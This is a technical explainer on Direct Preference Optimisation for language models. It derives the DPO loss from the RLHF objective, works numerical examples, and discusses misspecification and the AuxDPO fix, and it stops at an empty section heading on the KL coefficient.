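# Direct Preference Optimisation: its loss, its implicit reward and the local errors it leaves uncorrected

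## Training a language model from comparisons of its answers

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers in which a judge has marked one as better. It is used in post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, presented it as a shorter alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers were already using. RLHF trains one model to score answers and then trains the language model to earn high scores. DPO replaces both steps by training the language model to reduce a single number, called the loss, which is computed directly from the pairs.

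The derivation of that loss begins with the objective of RLHF, so the parts of RLHF have to come first.

### Tokens and the probability of an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce a response, a program samples one token, appends it to the text and repeats. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for a response of $T$ tokens, and $\pi$ for the model, which reinforcement learning calls the policy. The probability of the whole response is then a product over its tokens, a factorisation that Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

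$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Such products shrink quickly. If each token of a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.8, the answer as a whole has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-20}$. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

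For the 200-token answer the sum is about −44.6, and each token contributes −0.22. Halving the probability of one token, from 0.8 to 0.4, while leaving the others unchanged lowers the sum by 0.69, to −45.3. Reducing the probability of every token by about a third of one per cent would lower it by the same amount. Because the log-probability of a response is a total, it can't show whether one token's probability changed a lot or two hundred changed slightly. Both RLHF and DPO work with totals of this kind.

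### Supervised fine-tuning

Pretraining on web text leaves a model that continues documents. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that meets the question "What is the capital of France?" and carries on with the same question about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) cures this by imitation. Developers gather prompts with good responses and train the model to give those responses a higher probability, using the loss

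$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average, here over the training examples. This is the loss of pretraining again, except that the training code masks out the prompt, so that the model learns to write answers and not questions. The amount of data has grown a great deal. By Lambert's account, the recipe of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model of 2022 that set the pattern for RLHF, needed roughly ten thousand examples at this stage. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million, most of them synthetic.

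SFT provides a target for every token, but only as something to imitate. Its data contain no examples of answers to avoid and cannot show that one acceptable answer is better than another. Comparisons provide this missing information.

### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking which one is preferred. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) generates both responses and a person picks one. The chosen response is usually denoted $y_w$ (the winner) and the rejected one $y_l$ (the loser), so a dataset is a list of triplets $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt. The format is practical because both people and models can tell a good answer from a bad one much more easily than they can write a good one.

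Annotators often record how strongly they prefer an answer, as well as which one they prefer. Lambert shows a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that doesn't allow ties. Training usually uses only which answer was preferred. Other datasets start from ratings. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, scores several responses to each prompt, and its users pair the best response with a random lower-scoring one. Sometimes a rule can pick the better answer without a judge, as when only one of two solutions to a mathematics problem reaches the right answer.

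Models also now do much of the judging that people used to do. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of the same textbook, reports that in most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods, a frontier model rates the outputs of other models. The developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, took chosen responses from Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and rejected ones from the far smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, so a response's label depends on which model wrote it. The theory behind this choice is that the contrast between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them.

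However it is produced, the label only ranks one response above another, and both may contain mistakes. The chosen response may also have been preferred for reasons that nobody intended to reward. Annotators tend to favour long answers, certain kinds of formatting and agreement with their own beliefs, and the data reflect these preferences as well as their judgements of accuracy.

### The Bradley–Terry model

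A training method needs some link between the quality of a response, which nobody observes, and the choices that annotators make. Nearly all work in this area borrows the link from a statistical model for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. In their model each item has a positive strength $p$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i / (p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score $r$, the reward, gives the form that language-model training uses:

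$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the rewards of two responses differ by 1, the model predicts that annotators will pick the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, because $\sigma(1) = 1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings use the same curve on a different scale.

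The predicted choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rewards of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as rewards of 1 and 0, and adding any function of the prompt alone to both rewards leaves every prediction unchanged. The derivation of DPO relies on this fact.

The Bradley–Terry model makes a strong assumption about judges. It gives each response a single number, which rules out circular preferences, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Lambert warns that real measured preferences may not be so orderly, but treats the model as an approximation that often works well. The single number also combines everything an annotator cares about. A wrong date lowers it and a warm tone raises it, and their separate effects can't be recovered from the total.

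### KL divergence

RLHF also needs a measure of how far training has moved the model from where it began. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the same set of outcomes:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the average, over outcomes drawn from $P$, of how much more probable each outcome is under $P$ than under $Q$, measured on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

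Suppose a model can answer only "yes" or "no", and training changes its probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.5. The KL divergence of the new model from the old is $0.5 \log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 \log(0.5/0.1)$, or about 0.51 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two models gives about 0.37, so KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments and is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

In RLHF, the first argument of the divergence is the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and the second is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The average is therefore over responses that the policy produces. The divergence is very large if the policy often produces responses to which the reference model gives almost no probability. Dropping old responses increases it much less. If the policy drops responses that made up half of the reference model's probability and scales up the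 rest in proportion, the divergence is only $\log 2$, about 0.69.

### The older method and its objective

RLHF as Rafailov and colleagues set it out has three stages. SFT is the first. In the second, developers train a reward model, $r_\phi$, with its own parameters $\phi$. They usually start from the SFT model and add a layer that produces one number for a prompt and response together, often from the network's internal state at the last token. The training data are the preference pairs, and the loss is the negative log-probability that Bradley–Terry gives to the annotators' actual choices:

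$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

If the reward model's scores for the two answers differ by 1, the pair adds 0.31 to the sum in this average when the model ranks the answers correctly and 1.31 when it ranks them incorrectly.

The third stage is reinforcement learning. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model and writes responses to a set of prompts $\mathcal{D}$; the reward model scores them; and training adjusts the policy towards higher scores, less a penalty for leaving the reference model behind. The exact objective is

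$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

where $\beta > 0$, the KL coefficient, sets the price of departure. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for charging it. The reward model learned from responses of the SFT model, so its scores are trustworthy only for text of roughly that kind, and a policy that wandered off could collect high scores for bad answers. Without the penalty the policy might also collapse onto a handful of high-scoring responses and lose its variety.

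Ordinary gradient descent cannot maximise this expression directly, because the policy samples discrete tokens and that sampling is not differentiable. The standard method is Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes responses more probable when they score better than expected and clips each update so that the policy cannot move far in one step. Liu and colleagues point out that PPO needs another network, a critic, to estimate the expected score. A team running this stage has to manage four networks (policy, reference model, reward model and critic) and generate new text throughout. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. DPO keeps the objective and the preference pairs but does not require a reward model, a critic or generating text during training.

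### One bit for a whole response

After SFT, every label in this pipeline applies to a whole response. Lambert compares the set-up to a bandit problem in reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes one action and receives one reward. Here the action is the entire response. DPO learns from the same pairs, so it also gets one bit per comparison, which records which response won.

For some qualities one bit is a reasonable summary. Tone and length belong to an answer as a whole. Many failures, though, sit in a few words: a wrong figure, a dropped "not", an invented reference, a slip in one line of a calculation. Consider this invented answer to a request for basic facts about Mount Everest:

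> Mount Everest stands on the border between Nepal and China. Its summit is 8,849 metres above sea level. Tenzing Norgay and Edmund Hillary made the first confirmed ascent in May 1963.

The ascent took place in May 1953. Only one digit of the answer is wrong, so the error is clearly local.

Suppose the competing answer gives the correct year but leaves out the height and the border. An annotator who does not know the date will probably choose the fuller answer, and "1963" becomes part of a preferred response in the data. An annotator who does know it may reject the fuller answer, and the rejection then covers the true sentence about Nepal and China as well as the false one about the climb. Now suppose the competing answer is identical to the first except that it has 1953 in place of 1963. A reader comparing the two can see what the annotator objected to, but the label is still one bit about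 two whole responses, and training has to correct the digit through two sums of log-probabilities.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of a response led to its label. Enough pairs may solve it, since wrong dates should appear more often in rejected answers, while sentences about the border should appear equally often in chosen and rejected ones. But the policy may instead learn to tell the two apart by something else, such as their length or a particular opening phrase. The preference loss would then fall while the model kept writing 1963 nearly as often as before, a case of under-correction.

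Annotators could mark the wrong words in an answer, and researchers have proposed methods that learn from feedback on individual tokens, but Lambert notes that these methods make data collection more complicated. Most preference datasets record only which of two answers was preferred. It is not yet settled whether lowering the DPO loss on such data also corrects the few wrong tokens in a mostly right answer, or what in the mathematics or the data determines this.

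## Deriving the DPO loss from the reinforcement-learning objective

The last stage of RLHF trains a policy to earn high rewards without moving far from the reference model. If the policy can be any probability distribution, this problem has an exact solution, which was known before DPO. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for the best policy given a reward and solved it for the reward given a policy. Substituting this reward into the Bradley–Terry model removes the reward from training and leaves a loss on preference pairs.

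### The best policy for a given reward

An unrestricted policy can set its probabilities for each prompt separately, so it is enough to solve the problem for a single prompt $x$. Let $r$ be any reward function. The KL penalty, like the expected reward, is an average over the policy's own responses, so the whole RLHF objective fits under one average:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

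Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation. Writing $r/\beta$ as $\log \exp(r/\beta)$ then joins the three terms in a single logarithm:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

This is nearly a KL divergence. The trouble is that the values in the denominator need not add up to 1, so they do not form a probability distribution. Dividing them by their total fixes that. The total is called the partition function, a name from statistical physics:

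$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

In terms of $\pi^*$ the problem becomes

$$\min_\pi\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big) - \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ depends on the prompt, the reference model, the reward and $\beta$, but not on the policy, so changing the policy changes only the divergence. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

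The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a terse one and a polite one. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, their rewards are 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The multiplied values are 0.7 and $0.3 \times e^2 \approx 2.22$, and their total $Z$ is 2.92. Dividing by $Z$ gives the terse answer a probability of 0.24 and the polite one 0.76. This policy scores 0.54 on the objective. Leaving the reference model unchanged scores 0.30, and always giving the polite answer scores 0.40, because the penalty for moving so far from the reference model cancels most of the extra reward.

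Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ this way for real text, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{1000}$ responses of 200 tokens. RLHF avoids computing the sum by sampling responses and improving the policy gradually.

### Why the partition function cancels

Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its own best policy:

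$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The intractable sum is still there, but it is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and in the difference it disappears:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

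$Z(x)$ cancels only if both responses answer the same prompt. If the data had a single scored response for each prompt, each prompt's unknown $Z(x)$ would remain. Rafailov and colleagues show that $Z(x)$ also cancels under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to ranked lists, though Lambert notes that practitioners use that version far less.

Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$:

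$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

So far every step has been an identity about the best policy, which nobody has. DPO now puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place and adjusts $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the dataset. With the terms grouped by response, it is

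$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The DPO loss is the loss that RLHF uses to train its reward model, with the reward network's output replaced by a log-ratio of two language models' probabilities. Computing it for one pair requires four log-probabilities, one for each of the two responses under the policy and under the reference model. Because the reference model never changes, a developer can calculate its log-probabilities once, before training starts. Lambert estimates that this halves peak memory use.

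The derivation assumes that the annotated pairs were sampled from the reference model, but public datasets often contain text from another model. When Rafailov and colleagues had no access to the model that generated the responses, they first fine-tuned a model on the chosen responses and used it as the reference, to bring the reference closer to the data.

### The implicit reward

The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ in the loss is the implicit reward of a response. The reward margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. When training begins, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero. Afterwards, the implicit reward is positive for responses that training has made more probable and negative for those it has made less probable. It is a single number for the whole response, but it splits into a sum over tokens, as the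 log-probability of any sequence does.

An implicit reward is meaningful only in comparison with another for the same prompt. In the two-answer example, the true rewards are 0 and 1, while the implicit rewards of the best policy are −0.54 and 0.46. Both are lower than the true rewards by $\beta \log Z$, so the gap between them is still 1.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that the shift is harmless. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, $f(x)$. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices. They also have the same best policy, because adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies every term of $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$ and the normaliser $Z$ by the same factor, $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$, which cancels.

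The main theorem of the DPO paper is that each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one of the form $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$, provided the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. By the formula for the reward, subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward in the class leaves $\beta \log (\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which has this form. If two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ gave rewards differing by $f(x)$, then $\pi'$ would equal $\pi$ multiplied by $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$. Since the probabilities of each policy add up to 1, $f(x)$ must be zero, so there is only one such reward. In principle, therefore, replacing the reward network with a log-ratio does not restrict which rewards can be learned from comparisons.

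The log-ratio form does bring one constraint that a separate reward network lacks. Because the policy's probabilities add up to 1,

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big) = 1$$

If the implicit reward of one response to a prompt rises, the reward of at least one other response must fall, and that response may be absent from the data.

### A worked pair and the gradient

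Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.04, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. (Whole responses usually have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.) Before training the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. Now let training bring both probabilities to 0.03. The implicit rewards are

$$\hat r_w = 0.1 \log \frac{0.03}{0.02} \approx 0.041, \qquad \hat r_l = 0.1 \log \frac{0.03}{0.04} \approx -0.029$$

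The margin is 0.069 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.069) \approx 0.659$. The table adds two more points along the way.

| Policy's probability of chosen / rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 / 0.040 (start) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.025 / 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.675 | 0.491 |
| 0.030 / 0.030 | 0.069 | 0.659 | 0.483 |
| 0.050 / 0.010 | 0.230 | 0.585 | 0.443 |

At 0.025 and 0.035, the loss has fallen, but the policy would still produce the rejected response more often than the chosen one. This can happen because the loss depends on how the responses' probabilities have changed since the start of training and has no term for which response is now more probable.

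The gradient shows how each pair moves the parameters. Write $u$ for the margin. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(u)$ with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and the reference model's terms are constants, so the gradient of $u$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the gradients of the policy's two log-probabilities. Together these give

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

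A step of gradient descent raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$ scales both changes. At the start of training, it is 0.5 for every pair. If the implicit rewards rank a pair wrongly by a margin of 3, the factor is 0.95; if they rank it correctly by the same margin, it is 0.05 and the pair contributes little to the update. An appendix to the 2023 paper swaps the two rewards in this factor, which would give the largest weight to pairs already ranked correctly. The paper's main text and Lambert's step-by-step version have the signs right.

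The weight matters in practice. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method that raised the probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones without the weight, the model degenerated. But the weight is a single number for each pair, computed from the two totals, so it multiplies the gradient of every token in both responses equally, even if the responses differ in only one digit.

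The gradient involves no text that the policy itself has produced. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes this as partly an advantage, because PPO estimates its update from noisy samples, while DPO computes its loss exactly from the data, which may come from any model. The drawback is that no theorem connects a given fall in the DPO loss to a given rise in expected reward. The derivation shows where the minimum lies, but not how the policy changes as training moves towards it.

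### Early results against PPO

The 2023 experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 judged the DPO model's summary better than a human-written one about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Both models sampled at temperature 0, always picking the most probable next token. When people compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues also tested both models on news articles without further training. There, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

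Results from the following year favoured PPO instead. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) compared the methods on Anthropic's dialogue data, and human judges preferred PPO's answer in 45 cases and DPO's in 29, with 26 ties. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained both on the same preference data and found PPO ahead on average. PPO led by 1.3 points in reasoning, 2.9 in coding and 2.3 in safety, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. These gaps are modest and the models are now old, but the two methods were not interchangeable in practice, even though they share an objective on paper.

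### What the derivation takes for granted

DPO's equivalence with RLHF depends on four conditions, each of which could help explain why DPO might leave an error in place.

The derivation assumes that annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. This assumption fails if preferences are circular or if annotators want different things. RLHF has the same weakness because its reward model uses the same formula.

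The reference model has to give every response a probability above zero, a condition known as full support. Language models formally meet it because they give every token a probability above zero. In practice, a response with a probability of $10^{-60}$ is effectively impossible, so the theorem has little practical value for such responses.

The data must contain enough comparisons, over a wide enough range of responses, to determine the reward. Most datasets label each pair only once. A pair with one label looks like a pair on which annotators always agree, so its loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. The range of responses also matters. When *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* restricted training to the helpfulness part of the dialogue data, DPO's score fell from 0.615 to 0.544, close to the 0.532 of the model before preference training. PPO's score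 fell from 0.718 to 0.602 but stayed further above the starting model.

Finally, the policy must be able to represent any distribution over responses, because the first step of the derivation minimises the KL divergence by setting $\pi$ equal to $\pi^*$.

When all four conditions hold, local errors pose no special problem. Dividing the formula for $\pi^*$ at one response by the formula at another gives

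$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}\right)$$

The two versions of the Everest answer differ only in the year of the ascent. Suppose the reference model generates the 1963 version nine times as often as the 1953 version, and annotators shown both pick 1953 95% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 3. With $\beta = 0.5$, the exponential is $e^6$, about 403, so the ideal policy makes the correct version 45 times as probable as the wrong one. This policy needs no credit assignment, because it sets the probability of each complete response separately. If DPO leaves the wrong year in place, the cause must be a condition that does not hold, training that stopped short of the minimum, or a $\beta$ that is large relative to the reward gap.

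The last of these can happen even at the exact optimum. With $\beta = 2$ the exponential is only about 4.5, and the version with 1963 stays twice as probable as the correct one. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use such cases to object to the derivation. They argue that the substitution into Bradley–Terry is valid only if the optimal policy gives the chosen response the higher probability, and that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives when the reference model favours the rejected response too strongly.

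The algebra does not support so strong a conclusion. The formula for the reward difference holds whichever response the optimal policy favours, and with $\beta = 2$ an exact RLHF optimiser would leave the wrong year more probable than the right one, just as DPO would. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF's optimum can favour the rejected response, and they describe that as the right trade-off under its objective. Their practical argument still holds. As the table above illustrates, DPO can reduce its loss while the policy still favours the rejected response, and the gradient weakens as the margin grows. Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization, adds a constraint to the RLHF objective that pushes the chosen response's probability above the rejected one's.

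### When the policy cannot express the reward

No real language model meets the condition of an unrestricted policy. In a 2025 talk, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Aditya Gopalan described the ideal as a "tabular" model, in which each output probability can move independently of the others. A real model has billions of parameters, but there are vastly more possible prompts and responses, and they all share those parameters. Raising the probability of one response therefore changes the probabilities of others that nobody compared with it.

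Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, work out what DPO does in that case. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of implicit rewards that the model can express with some setting of its parameters. Let $p^*$ be the true probability that annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$, let $p_r$ be the probability that a reward $r$ predicts, and let $n$ be the number of times the dataset compares the two. With clean labels and perfect optimisation, DPO returns the implicit reward

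$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{x,\,y,\,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x) \,\|\, p_r(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)$$

DPO thus looks for the reward, among those the model can express, whose predicted choices are closest to the real ones. If the model can express the true reward, every divergence in the sum can be zero and the counts make no difference. Otherwise, the model must fit some comparisons badly, and which ones depends on the counts. Statisticians call this misspecification.

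Their smallest example has one prompt, three responses and a policy with one parameter. Response A has a reward of 1, B has 2 and C has 0, so B is the best. The policy gives the three responses probabilities in proportion to

$$\pi_\theta(A) \propto e^{\theta}, \qquad \pi_\theta(B) \propto e^{-\theta}, \qquad \pi_\theta(C) \propto 1$$

The reference model has $\theta = 0$, which gives each response probability 1/3 and an average reward of 1. Raising $\theta$ makes A more probable and B less probable, and lowering it does the opposite. Under the true reward, both A and B should be more probable than C, but no value of $\theta$ achieves this.

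If most of the comparisons in the data are between A and C, annotators prefer A in 73% of those, and the policy can reproduce that only by raising $\theta$, which lowers the probability of B. With 50 comparisons of A and C, 5 of each other pair, and $\beta = 1$, the loss reaches its minimum at $\theta = 0.40$, where the probabilities are 0.47 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.32 for C. Although the labels were correct, training has made B, the best response, the least likely of the three and reduced the average reward from 1 to 0.90. With ten comparisons of each pair, the minimum moves to $\theta = -0.43$, the probability of B rises to 0.48 and the average reward rises to 1.17.

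The same reward and policy class can thus give opposite results depending on which pairs are compared. Balanced sampling does not always help. If the reference model starts at $\theta = 2$, where it already gives A a probability of 0.87, balanced comparisons lower the average reward slightly, from 0.90 to 0.87. A developer would have to know the true reward in advance to choose comparison counts that were sure to help. Ordinary preference datasets are also far from balanced, since most responses in them are compared with only one other.

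RLHF with an accurate reward model cannot fail in this way. The reference model is one of the policies available to it, and has a KL penalty of zero. The best available policy must score at least as well on the objective, and since the penalty is never negative, its average reward must be at least as high as the reference model's. In the skewed example, RLHF would lower $\theta$ and favour B, because its training depends on the reward for each response, regardless of how often annotators compared that response with C.

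This advantage depends on the reward model being right. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two methods under perfect optimisation and unlimited data, and find that the ranking depends on what each model can express. If the reward model can express the true reward but the policy model cannot express the best policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and in some cases strictly better. If the policy model is expressive enough but the reward model is too small, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, because it skips the reward-modelling stage, where information would be lost. This second case is realistic, since InstructGPT paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion. When both models are too limited, neither method is better in general.

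Shi and colleagues also find a difference that does not depend on capacity. They construct a task in which the reward depends on only $k$ features out of $d$. After $n$ comparisons, a reward model that exploits this sparsity has an error of order $(k \log d)/n$, while the error of DPO is at least of order $d/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, the gap is a factor of about a hundred, constants aside. It arises because expressing the reward through the policy distorts the reward's sparse structure. The task is artificial, but a reward that depends on a few details of a response is sparse in a similar sense. The result therefore gives some reason to expect DPO to need more data than a good reward model to handle local errors.

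The three-response example proves that DPO can make a policy worse even with perfect data, but it is harder to say how often this happens in real models. A model with billions of parameters can satisfy far more comparisons at once than the example's one-parameter policy. Still, a dataset has the same imbalance if most of its pairs differ in tone or length and only a few isolate a wrong date. If the shared parameters cannot satisfy both kinds of comparison, training will favour the more numerous kind.

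### The AuxDPO repair

Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss, AuxDPO, that gives the part of the reward the policy cannot express somewhere else to go. It adds an auxiliary variable $\delta$ for each response in the training data and includes it in the margin:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \delta(x,y_w) - \delta(x,y_l)$$

Left free, the new variables could explain all the labels by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore restricts them to values that satisfy

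$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0$$

with the gradient taken at the reference model's parameters. The left-hand side is the direction in which a reward of $\delta$ would push the policy at its first step of reinforcement learning. Setting it to zero means that $\delta$ may absorb only those parts of the reward that would not have moved the policy anyway.

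In the three-response example, the condition is $\delta(A) = \delta(B)$, with $\delta(C)$ free. The true rewards 1, 2 and 0 then split exactly into implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0, plus auxiliary values of 1.5, 1.5 and 0. Every comparison fits perfectly, so how often each pair appears in the data no longer affects the result. With $\beta = 1$, the parameter is −0.5, B gets a probability of 0.51 and the average reward rises to 1.20. In general, AuxDPO is guaranteed only to come close to RLHF's solution, and only when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy near the reference model, because the argument relies on a linear approximation of the parameters' effect there.

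For language models, the implementation replaces the exact condition with a penalty computed on each batch. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. The original model answered 25.4% of the questions correctly. DPO raised this to 27.1% and AuxDPO to 39.3%, while IPO and DPOP, two other modifications of DPO, reached 31.7% and 32.6%. The gap was smaller when the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself: DPO scored 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. At this model size, AuxDPO used about 82 GiB of memory on the busiest processors, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

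Gopalan and colleagues tested whether misspecification was holding DPO back by restricting the policy further and checking whether AuxDPO's advantage grew. This is a more direct test than comparing scores alone, since any change to a loss may happen to suit a benchmark. They trained only some layers of Llama and Qwen models, and in the most restricted settings only the last layer or a small adapter added to it. AuxDPO clearly outperformed DPO in these most restricted settings, as the theory predicts. The models had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much of the effect remains in much larger ones.

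## What the KL coefficient controls

In the RLHF objective, the KL coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the DPO loss, it multiplies a log-ratio inside the logistic function. If the derivation's conditions hold, both uses lead to the same policy at the exact optimum. Real training stops short of that optimum and uses limited data, so the two uses are no longer equivalent.

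### A price and a scale

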